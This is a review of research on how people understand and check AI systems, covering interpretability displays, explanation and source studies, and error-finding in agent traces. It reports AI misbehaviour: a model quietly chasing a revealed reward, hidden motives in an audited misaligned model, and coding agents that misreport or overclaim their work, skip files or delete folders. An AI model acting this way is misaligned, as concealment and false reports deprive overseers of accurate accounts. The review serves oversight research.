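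The other predictor was agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. It correlated at about 0.85 with all three measures of understanding on one dataset, and less strongly on a second, where the results were not statistically significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as those between butterfly species, did not predict readability. Neither did relying on the same image regions as people do.

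AligNet-style training, which makes models group images more as people do, might therefore also make their features more readable. Colin and colleagues suggest using odd-one-out judgements for this purpose, but they compared existing models and did not retrain any.

They also conclude that readability is unrelated to a model's capability, but six models are too few to establish that. Plausibility and performance at dividing an image into its parts had a correlation of −0.77, which would be a strong trade-off if it held across more models, but with only six it falls just short of statistical significance. DINOv3 is better evidence for their view, since it is among the most capable of the six and among the more readable foundation models.

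*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that changes in architecture have made individual neurons easier to understand in newer models. Almost no neurons were interpretable in the last layer of one older image model, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata also thinks that researchers can study neurons directly, without a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. If so, the autoencoders may account for some of the difficulty that Colin and colleagues' participants had. But the two results are not directly comparable, because an experienced researcher with good tools may find a neuron easy to interpret when a member of the public with nine photos and a few seconds does not. Most displays are for people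 more like the member of the public.

### Teaching people a machine's concepts

A display can also show people evidence they do not yet understand and leave them to learn it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) picture human and machine knowledge as overlapping circles, much as Amershi and colleagues pictured perception. Schut and colleagues tried to extend the human circle rather than keep communication inside the overlap. They worked with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person.

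Some of what such programs learn is familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the match may be weaker in the deeper layers, which drive stronger play. In another network that plays at grandmaster level, the early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers. A display in familiar chess terms would therefore describe the early stages of the calculation better than the later ones.

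Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero's later layers, treating each concept as a vector v in the space of the network's internal activity. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of a position. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and required that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal states along the preferred and rejected continuations. The preferred continuation therefore has at least as much of the concept as the rejected one. (For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.) Among the vectors that met this condition, they looked for one with few non-zero entries, to keep the concept simple.

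They then kept only the candidate concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if another AI got better at similar positions after studying examples of it, and new if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in games between people.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are lined up against Black's weakened king, and most players would press the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers could describe the concept only roughly, as manoeuvres that span the whole board.

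Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn such concepts from examples, without names or explanations. They first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the players' scores for finding AlphaZero's moves rose from 0 to 42 percent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44.

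All four players improved, but the study is small. Each player solved only about a dozen puzzles per phase, so the smallest gain probably amounts to one more puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and in one reported case the learning failed. The score also measures agreement with AlphaZero, and a player who has learned to predict its moves is not necessarily better at spotting its mistakes, as a supervisor would need to. Still, the result suggests that people can increase their overlap with machines by learning from them, at least if they are exceptional experts in a field with plenty of good examples.

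### Turning internal activity into text

A language model's evidence is harder to show than a region of a photo or a position on a board. Between reading a prompt and writing a word, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that mean nothing to a reader. One approach is to train a second language model to translate them. *LatentQA* describes one that answers open-ended questions about another model's activations. The researchers had to generate their own training examples, which pair activations with known answers.

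In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) check each translation by translating it back, so they don't need known answers. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for keeping the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small. Leaving something important out of the description lowers the reward, because the reconstructor cannot recover it. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the original activations.

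The two copies could meet this goal with text that is false, or that carries a private code instead of its apparent meaning. To check for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the text's ordinary meaning.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses. They gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the change was strong enough, "mouse"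 and "house" became the most common rhymes. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

A second edit is more convincing because it did not contain the words the model was meant to produce. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model to match, it gave odd numbers much more often.

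So the descriptions contain real information about the model, but also a substantial number of false claims. When the model was given a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. But they could establish this only for claims about the prompt, which anyone can check against the prompt. Supervisors most want to read claims about what the model believes or intends, and there is no original to check those against. The descriptions are easy to understand, but readers cannot tell from the wording which claims are false.

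For this reason, the researchers use the descriptions to form hypotheses and test them by other means. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method, which traces the network's calculations, supported this.

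Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an auditor had to discover the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the method's text descriptions of the model's activations, and less than 3 percent of the time without them, even with other tools for examining the model's internals. This is a large relative improvement, but at least 85 percent of the audits using the descriptions still failed. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation it translates.

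A simpler kind of tool lists the concepts a model represents at each stage of its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary work on a version that discards noisy data and filters out spurious words. This version revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably. A filtered list is easier to read, but its faithfulness depends partly on whether the filter removes the right words.

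Demand for such tools is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what they do. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work, which has proved difficult, and now concentrates on research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text has proved easier, and Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitoring models in use. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

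## When can a person check an AI's answer?

People usually need to know whether an AI's answer is right, and even faithful, readable evidence of how the model reached it may not show them. A pathologist, for example, can know exactly which cells a model relied on and still not know whether the patient has cancer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They admit that this may sound self-evident, but point out that most research on explanations has pursued other goals, such as showing a model's reasoning faithfully.

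The theory covers only situations in which an AI gives advice on one case, perhaps with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. It does not cover other uses of explanations, such as helping developers find faults in a model. Success means complementary performance, either in accuracy or in the effort needed to reach a decision.

### Following a path through a maze

Suppose a person needs to know whether a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit, and an AI answers "yes". Without an explanation, the person can only trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also marks a path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. This is faster than solving the maze because the person only has to follow one path, not search for it.

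Fok and Weld compare this with a family of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring can take exponential time, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each link once. Most tasks lie between these problems and ones that can't be checked. An explanation can also help without fully verifying the answer. If the AI marked only 90 percent of the path, the person would still have much less left to search.

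When answers are easy to check, even a poor AI is useful. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10 percent of the time, but its explanations let people recognise every correct answer. Someone who is 80 percent accurate alone would accept those answers and classify the remaining images themselves, reaching 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 percent accuracy. Someone who is 50 percent accurate alone would reach 55 percent. In general, the team's accuracy is a + (1 − a)h, where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. For example, an AI that is right 70 percent of the time and a person who gets 60 percent of the rest right would have a team accuracy of 88 percent. The more the person struggles with the same cases as the AI, the lower h is and the less the team gains.

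Marking a path through the maze only helps a person check the answer "yes, a path exists". If the marked path runs through a wall, there may still be another path, and the person has to solve the maze to find out. An AI that answers "no" has no path to mark. In a flat maze, a designer could have it mark an unbroken wall that separates the entrance from the exit, which is as easy to trace as a path. Few real tasks offer anything similar. A pathologist can confirm that a slide contains a tumour by looking at one group of cells, but has to examine the whole slide to confirm that it contains none.

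Highlighting the text behind an AI's answer can be enough for a person to check it in one task but not in another. Suppose an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm. That sentence settles the question. Now suppose the AI is asked whether a film review is positive. It answers "positive" and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. The answer is wrong, even though the highlighted words are favourable and may be what the model relied on. To find the error, the person has to read the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

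Sometimes an explanation exposes a mistake. If a model diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust it. Students in an earlier experiment likewise distrusted a wolf classifier once they saw that it relied on snow. Fok and Weld doubt that explanations often expose mistakes, since a model can be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review. It can also be right for a bad reason, and the person may then reject a correct answer. Even someone who correctly rejects the AI's answer has saved no time, because they still have to solve the case.

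Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, it largely doesn't matter whether an explanation is faithful to how the AI reached its answer. A path marked through a maze need not resemble the way the AI searched, so long as it avoids the walls. Faithfulness matters more over many decisions, and Fok and Weld accept that it can help people learn what a system is capable of. It would also matter to a hospital that wants to know whether its tumour model will still work with a new scanner.

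Psychologists found that a group working on a puzzle or mathematical problem often needs only one member with the right answer, provided that this member can demonstrate it to the others. For this to work, the group needs a shared set of terms or rules and enough information to reach a solution. The other members must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the person who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to present it. Whether a person can verify an AI's answer therefore depends on their knowledge as well as on the display. For example, a patient may be unable to confirm a tumour from a heatmap that is enough for a pathologist.

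### Does the evidence support the theory?

Fok and Weld tested their theory against published experiments, listed in a table with 29 entries. In five of these, they judged that the explanation enabled verification, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The tasks were solving mazes, answering trivia questions, answering questions from Wikipedia, and two kinds of multiple-choice test in which people could interact with the AI. The other 24 entries include predictions of reoffending, loan decisions, fake hotel reviews and the treatment of sepsis. Twenty-one showed no complementary performance. The remaining three did, but they also showed it when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, so it can't be attributed to the explanations.

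The split looks perfect, but Fok and Weld do not say how they decided which explanations enable verification, and they were classifying experiments whose results had already been published. For example, two entries involve multiple-choice questions about long texts, and in both the AI explained its answer in prose. Fok and Weld class one as not enabling verification, and people gained nothing from it. The other let people question the AI, and they class it as enabling verification, with a gain in performance. Follow-up questions may well make an answer easier to check, but someone who already knew the results could have chosen that distinction to fit them. Fok and Weld also class the explanations for a set of logic questions as not enabling verification, without saying why, even though those questions have definite right answers. The table therefore illustrates the theory well but is a weak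 test of it. A fair test would need people who had not seen the results to classify the explanations.

The theory makes testable predictions. Suppose the maze has three exits and the question is which is closest to the entrance. Fok and Weld predict that marking only the shortest path to the AI's chosen exit won't produce complementary performance, because the person still can't compare it with the paths to the other exits. Marking the shortest paths to all three exits should. An experiment comparing the two displays would keep the task the same and change only how far people can check the answer.

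Much more evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each human-AI team with the person alone or the AI alone, whichever performed better on average in that experiment. This baseline is demanding, though less so than choosing the better of the two answers in every case. On average, the teams did worse than the baseline by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

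The human-AI teams did considerably better than people working alone (g = 0.64). But a person who simply copied a more accurate AI's answers would also do better than they would alone, so this gain is not evidence that anyone checked the AI's answers.

Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. This would follow from the theory if most of the explanations did not enable verification, but Vaccaro and colleagues did not classify them by whether they did. The partners' relative skill did make a difference. Teams beat the baseline when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46) and fell short of it when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface for two tasks, and the AI was 73 percent accurate on both. When identifying birds in photos, people alone were 81 percent accurate and the team was 90 percent accurate.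 When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 percent accurate and the team was 69 percent accurate.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which fits the point about the checker's knowledge. This is a problem for anyone relying on human supervision, because as AI improves, it outperforms people on more tasks. Results also varied widely between experiments. About 85 percent of them came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not reliably different from zero.

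Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same experiments and found that participants rarely had a chance to learn. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and were never told whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. When people got explanations but no feedback, human–AI teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.31, from 148 results). When people got both, the teams tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30, from 24 results), although the uncertainty range, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero.

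None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so something else about them may account for the difference. If the effect of feedback is real, Fok and Weld's theory is too narrow, because an explanation that doesn't show whether a particular answer is correct could still help someone who has learned which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. Outside the laboratory, though, this learning is often slow. A pathologist may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was correct, or never find out.

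### Sources, explanations and uncertainty scores

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. These reasons support the answer but may not describe how the model arrived at it. The system can also link to sources, show passages from them or indicate how uncertain it is.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three ways of helping people check answers. An AI had extracted five facts from each of three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced some of its answers with plausible wrong ones, so that on average 30 percent of the answers each participant saw were wrong. The 162 participants judged whether each answer was correct. They were split into three groups of 54: one had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched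 the answer according to a standard search formula, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

| Support | Seconds per judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% |

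The last column is calculated from the two before it. If exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6. Irons and colleagues likewise report that the group with explanations caught significantly fewer errors than the other two groups.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because those with explanations accepted nearly all the correct answers as well as most of the wrong ones. With a more reliable AI, accuracy would be an even more misleading measure of how well people check answers. If only 5 percent of the answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, those with explanations would be about 95 percent accurate and those with the full article about 90 percent, even though those with explanations would still accept most of the wrong answers.

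The explanations were probably more persuasive because participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. The researchers had actually asked the model to justify the answer, although for some wrong answers it pointed out the error instead. Participants therefore had reason to treat a one-sided argument as a second opinion. A model asked for an honest assessment, or for the case on both sides, might mislead fewer people.

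For simple facts, such as the location of a study, all three groups were similarly accurate, since one sentence can settle the question. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. People with passages fell in between, but their accuracy was not significantly different from that of the full-article group. They also accepted fewer of these answers than the full-article group did. Like the marked path in the maze, a passage can confirm a claim, but a claim missing from the passage may still be supported elsewhere in the article. Irons and colleagues speculate that people who could not find enough support preferred to reject the answer. Much of the work people now give AI agents ends in long summaries of this kind.

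In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. They showed 308 people an AI's answers to eight difficult yes-or-no questions, half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with a correct answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
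|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only the AI's answer agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. Sources raised agreement with correct answers and lowered it with wrong ones. But adding an explanation to the sources removed most of this protection against wrong answers, perhaps because the answer then seemed complete.

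The sources might have helped more if people had opened them, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but ignored them. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because those who clicked were more careful. Even after opening a source, people accepted the wrong answer in almost two thirds of cases. Kim and colleagues had found all the sources to be real and relevant, which made them better than many in everyday use.

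Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the AI wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with 69.7 percent of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3 percent of those whose explanations were consistent. A contradiction is easy to check because all the evidence is on the screen, but an explanation without one can still be entirely false.

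Showing how uncertain a model is could let people save their checking for the doubtful parts of an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a study in which 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with the help of a language model that was wrong on four of them. They could also open links or search the web. There were four groups of 48 people. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, one saw scores for each step of the reasoning, one saw scores for individual words, and one saw no scores.

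The scores for individual words raised people's agreement with the model from 67.4 to 73.0 percent. Scores for each reasoning step left agreement unchanged but made people check less. People who saw these step scores opened links on 31.8 percent of the questions, compared with 55.7 percent for people without scores, and searched the web on 24.7 percent, compared with 34.2 percent. They also became less confident in their own answers. None of the scores made people more accurate. The four groups were right between 61.7 and 65.7 percent of the time, and the group without scores did best, though not by a significant margin.

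Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people who saw the scores for each step may have felt able to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. If so, the scores were a poor substitute for checking other sources. An uncertainty score describes how uncertain the model is, but a language model can be confident and wrong, so the score is one more claim the reader can't check. The levels of detail are also hard to compare because their scores came from different methods. The scores for words used the probabilities with which the model had chosen them, while for the other two levels the researchers asked the model how uncertain it was.

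The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes scepticism, verification and reliance, which experiments often treat as one. Scepticism is suspecting that an answer may need checking, verification is checking it against another source, and reliance is letting it affect the decision. Most studies measure reliance and infer the other two from it. According to the review, providing sources works relatively well because it makes checking easier. General warnings that the AI can make mistakes are easy for companies to add, but their effects are weak and mixed. In one study, such a warning made no difference to how much medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

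*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) shows how people can become more sceptical without changing what they do. It presents an interface that breaks a language model's answer into separate claims and matches each with claims and evidence from the source papers. The interface marks unsupported claims and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. Ordinary citations cannot alert a reader to such omissions.

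Twenty-six researchers at NASA edited AI-written texts about Mars missions, using *PaperTrail* and a simpler interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers. With *PaperTrail*, their average trust in the language model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, a medium-sized effect (d = 0.44). Yet they kept about as much of the AI's text as before, with a similarity score of 0.75 compared with 0.73, where 1 means no changes. They also found *PaperTrail* harder to use, and it took about 90 seconds to answer a new question.

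Martin-Boyle and colleagues think that time pressure and the effort of learning the interface may have kept people from acting on their doubts. The study also measured reliance by counting changed words rather than corrected errors, so a researcher who found and fixed one false number would score almost the same as one who changed nothing. The study therefore doesn't show whether claim-by-claim evidence helps people catch mistakes, but it suggests that a fall in trust is poor evidence that they will.

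### Questions with no answer to check

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers. However, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may have a prediction of whether that person will reoffend, which nobody can check when the decision is made. Fok and Weld point out that such outcomes depend partly on chance and on circumstances that no record contains. Two loan applicants with identical files could get the same prediction, and then one could repay while the other defaults. No explanation drawn from the files could have shown which applicant would repay.

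By the usual definition, which Fok and Weld call *outcome-graded reliance*, people rely on an AI appropriately when they accept its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Overreliance, meaning accepting a wrong output, is also judged by outcome. This definition works well for mazes and for facts in an article, where a careful person could have found the error, but it works badly for predictions. Under it, the lender would be right to follow the AI on one applicant and wrong to follow it on the other, despite having no way to tell them apart. The definition also doesn't measure how well a team performs. In the image-sorting example, both people accept the AI's answers exactly when they are correct, so both have perfect outcome-graded reliance, but one team is right 82 percent of the time and the other 55 percent.

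Fok and Weld prefer *strategy-graded reliance*, under which people should follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would, and not otherwise. If a person is right 60 percent of the time and the AI 99.999 percent, the person should follow the AI when unsure, and that decision is still correct in the rare case where the AI is wrong.

If people know only how accurate they and the AI are overall, their best strategy is always to follow the more accurate of the two, and the team can then never beat that one. They can do better if they recognise situations in which one of them is less reliable. Experienced photographers, for example, let the camera set the exposure but override it in snow, where it tends to err. People can also use the content of the advice. If an AI rarely raises false alarms, a doctor can accept its positive findings and examine the negative ones more closely.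 According to Fok and Weld, an AI's explanation seldom adds anything to these strategies unless it helps the person verify the answer.

Strategy-graded reliance is the fairer standard for predictions, but it requires people to check the AI's record and their own instead of the answer. They can do this for groups of cases. For example, if a tool accurately gives each of 1,000 released defendants a 30 percent risk of reoffending, about 300 of them will reoffend. But a court never learns whether the defendants it detained would have reoffended, and its records contain arrests and convictions, which are not the same as offences. If judges followed the tool's advice and detained the defendants it rated most dangerous, there is the least evidence about its accuracy for that group. Fok and Weld acknowledge that misjudging whether the person or the AI is more accurate can make the team perform worse.

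Other judgements can't be checked against a later outcome. Whether a summary is clear or a reply has the right tone depends on the reader's standard, which can change during reading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of EvalGen, a tool that helps developers set up automatic checks of a language model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and writes several candidate checks for each. The developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

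Shankar and colleagues studied nine developers whose criteria changed as they graded AI outputs. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading showed them what their criteria were. Some went back and changed earlier grades. The researchers call this *criteria drift* and conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before seeing outputs. The study was small and all its participants did the same task, so it shows that drift occurs but not how common it is.

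People's criteria drift partly because they learn, as when a developer notices a kind of error they hadn't thought of. But people may also be taking their standards from the outputs they are judging. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that after people saw outputs, they were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability, and some of their earlier concerns became less prominent. The paper raises the question of how much of this is real drift and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs. For example, a fluent but inaccurate summary could draw people's attention to fluency. An interface could guard against this by having people write down their criteria before they see any outputs, and by recording each later change next to the output that prompted it. A colleague could then judge whether the new standard is better or only easier to meet.

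## How well do people catch errors in an AI agent's finished work?

An AI agent's finished work is the product of many steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result, whereas a person checking a single answer has only one claim to compare with its evidence. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 tasks that agents had carried out on the web, such as finding the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. On average, an agent took about 12 steps and visited five pages, but a reviewer needed only three of the steps and two of the pages to verify the answer. The rest were page loads, failed attempts and abandoned searches, and a reviewer who opens the full record doesn't know in advance which steps matter.

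Agents also make assumptions, because no user can specify everything. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The teacher confirms that the price matches the aquarium's website and has the agent buy the tickets. On arrival there is a surcharge, because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state, and checking the price did not reveal that assumption.

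*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of a coding agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. For example, an agent that fixes a bug could delete a folder along the way, and someone who reviewed only the fix would not find out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, searched 355,942 actions from real coding sessions for commands that are hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. They found 1,148, or about 0.3 percent.

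### The agent writes its own report

Most people start with the summary the agent writes when it finishes. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, this summary mentioned about one action in eleven. A useful summary leaves out most of the steps, but readers then depend on the agent to choose what they need to know.

The summary can also be wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the records of the work. In 37 percent, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. In one case, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and wrote that this ensured they would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every command that began with a comment, and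 all the commands it was meant to run did.

Both studies used the same public collection of coding sessions. *SWE-chat* (2026), the paper that introduced it, notes that agents rarely signal uncertainty and that users usually find errors only when they inspect the output.

Reports can mislead by omission too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files. In 67.9 percent of the runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4 percent of those runs, its report claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

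AI agents sometimes don't report what they changed. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) covers 739 trials in which an agent damaged data. In about one in five, the agent left no usable description of what had changed, usually because it reached its turn limit before writing a report.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, 62.6 percent of respondents had doubted that an agent had done what it claimed, and 67.0 percent said they checked its reasoning or logs. These figures don't measure how often people find the errors when they check.

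### What people missed in a standard trace

Agents usually give the user a *trace*, a readable record of their plan, actions and stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using a trace. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company and used Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser. Its trace describes every action in text, summarises groups of actions and includes screenshots.

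In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could watch the agent, correct it and try again. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to collect recipes, and ten of twelve to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The participant could easily have counted the items in the browser, but the log seemed to make that unnecessary.

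The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Participants noticed the estimate in three of these attempts, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

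Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Several read the final answer and opened the trace only if something looked odd, a strategy that misses errors that produce plausible numbers. The study does not report how often people caught errors, because it counted wrong results at the end and not the mistakes people corrected along the way.

### Three ways to summarise a trace

The second study compared three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand from real runs. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The *citation* design gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. The *specification* design had a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet and a list of assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum membership need not cover guests.

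Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether each answer was correct. They could also choose "insufficient information", which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks. Each design came with two wrong answers and one correct one.

| Design | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
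| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this, because it shows which steps the agent took but not how well it carried them out. An agent can go to the right website, look for the right thing and still misread the page. Seeing the process does help when a step is missing. In one task, the agent had to find hikes recommended by people with children, and a participant found the error by noticing that no step checked whether the reviewers had children.

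The ranking of the designs is uncertain. Each design was tested on different tasks, so some of the difference may come from how hard the errors were to spot. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged 9 of 23 cases correctly with the flowchart and 15 with the specification, a gap of only six judgements. People also took longest with the specification, partly because they went back to the full trace more often to work out how the specification's separate items fitted together.

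### Faster and more confident, but no more errors found

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a browser.

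| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time, when people correctly found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence, when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. If results follow a bell curve, a g of −0.65 means that a typical successful search with the new interface was faster than about 74 percent of those with the old interface. A g of 0.85 means that a typical person who missed an error with the new interface was more confident than about 80 percent of those who missed one with the old interface. For accuracy, the equivalent figure is 57 percent, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

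All three effects are uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95 percent interval for time saved, −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero, and the interval for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes it. Across all answers, right and wrong, people saved only about 12 seconds.

The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more errors. The percentages and average ratings in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. They wrongly rejected two correct answers with the standard trace and none with the new interface. Participants found errors sooner with the new interface, but they also felt surer about the ones they missed.

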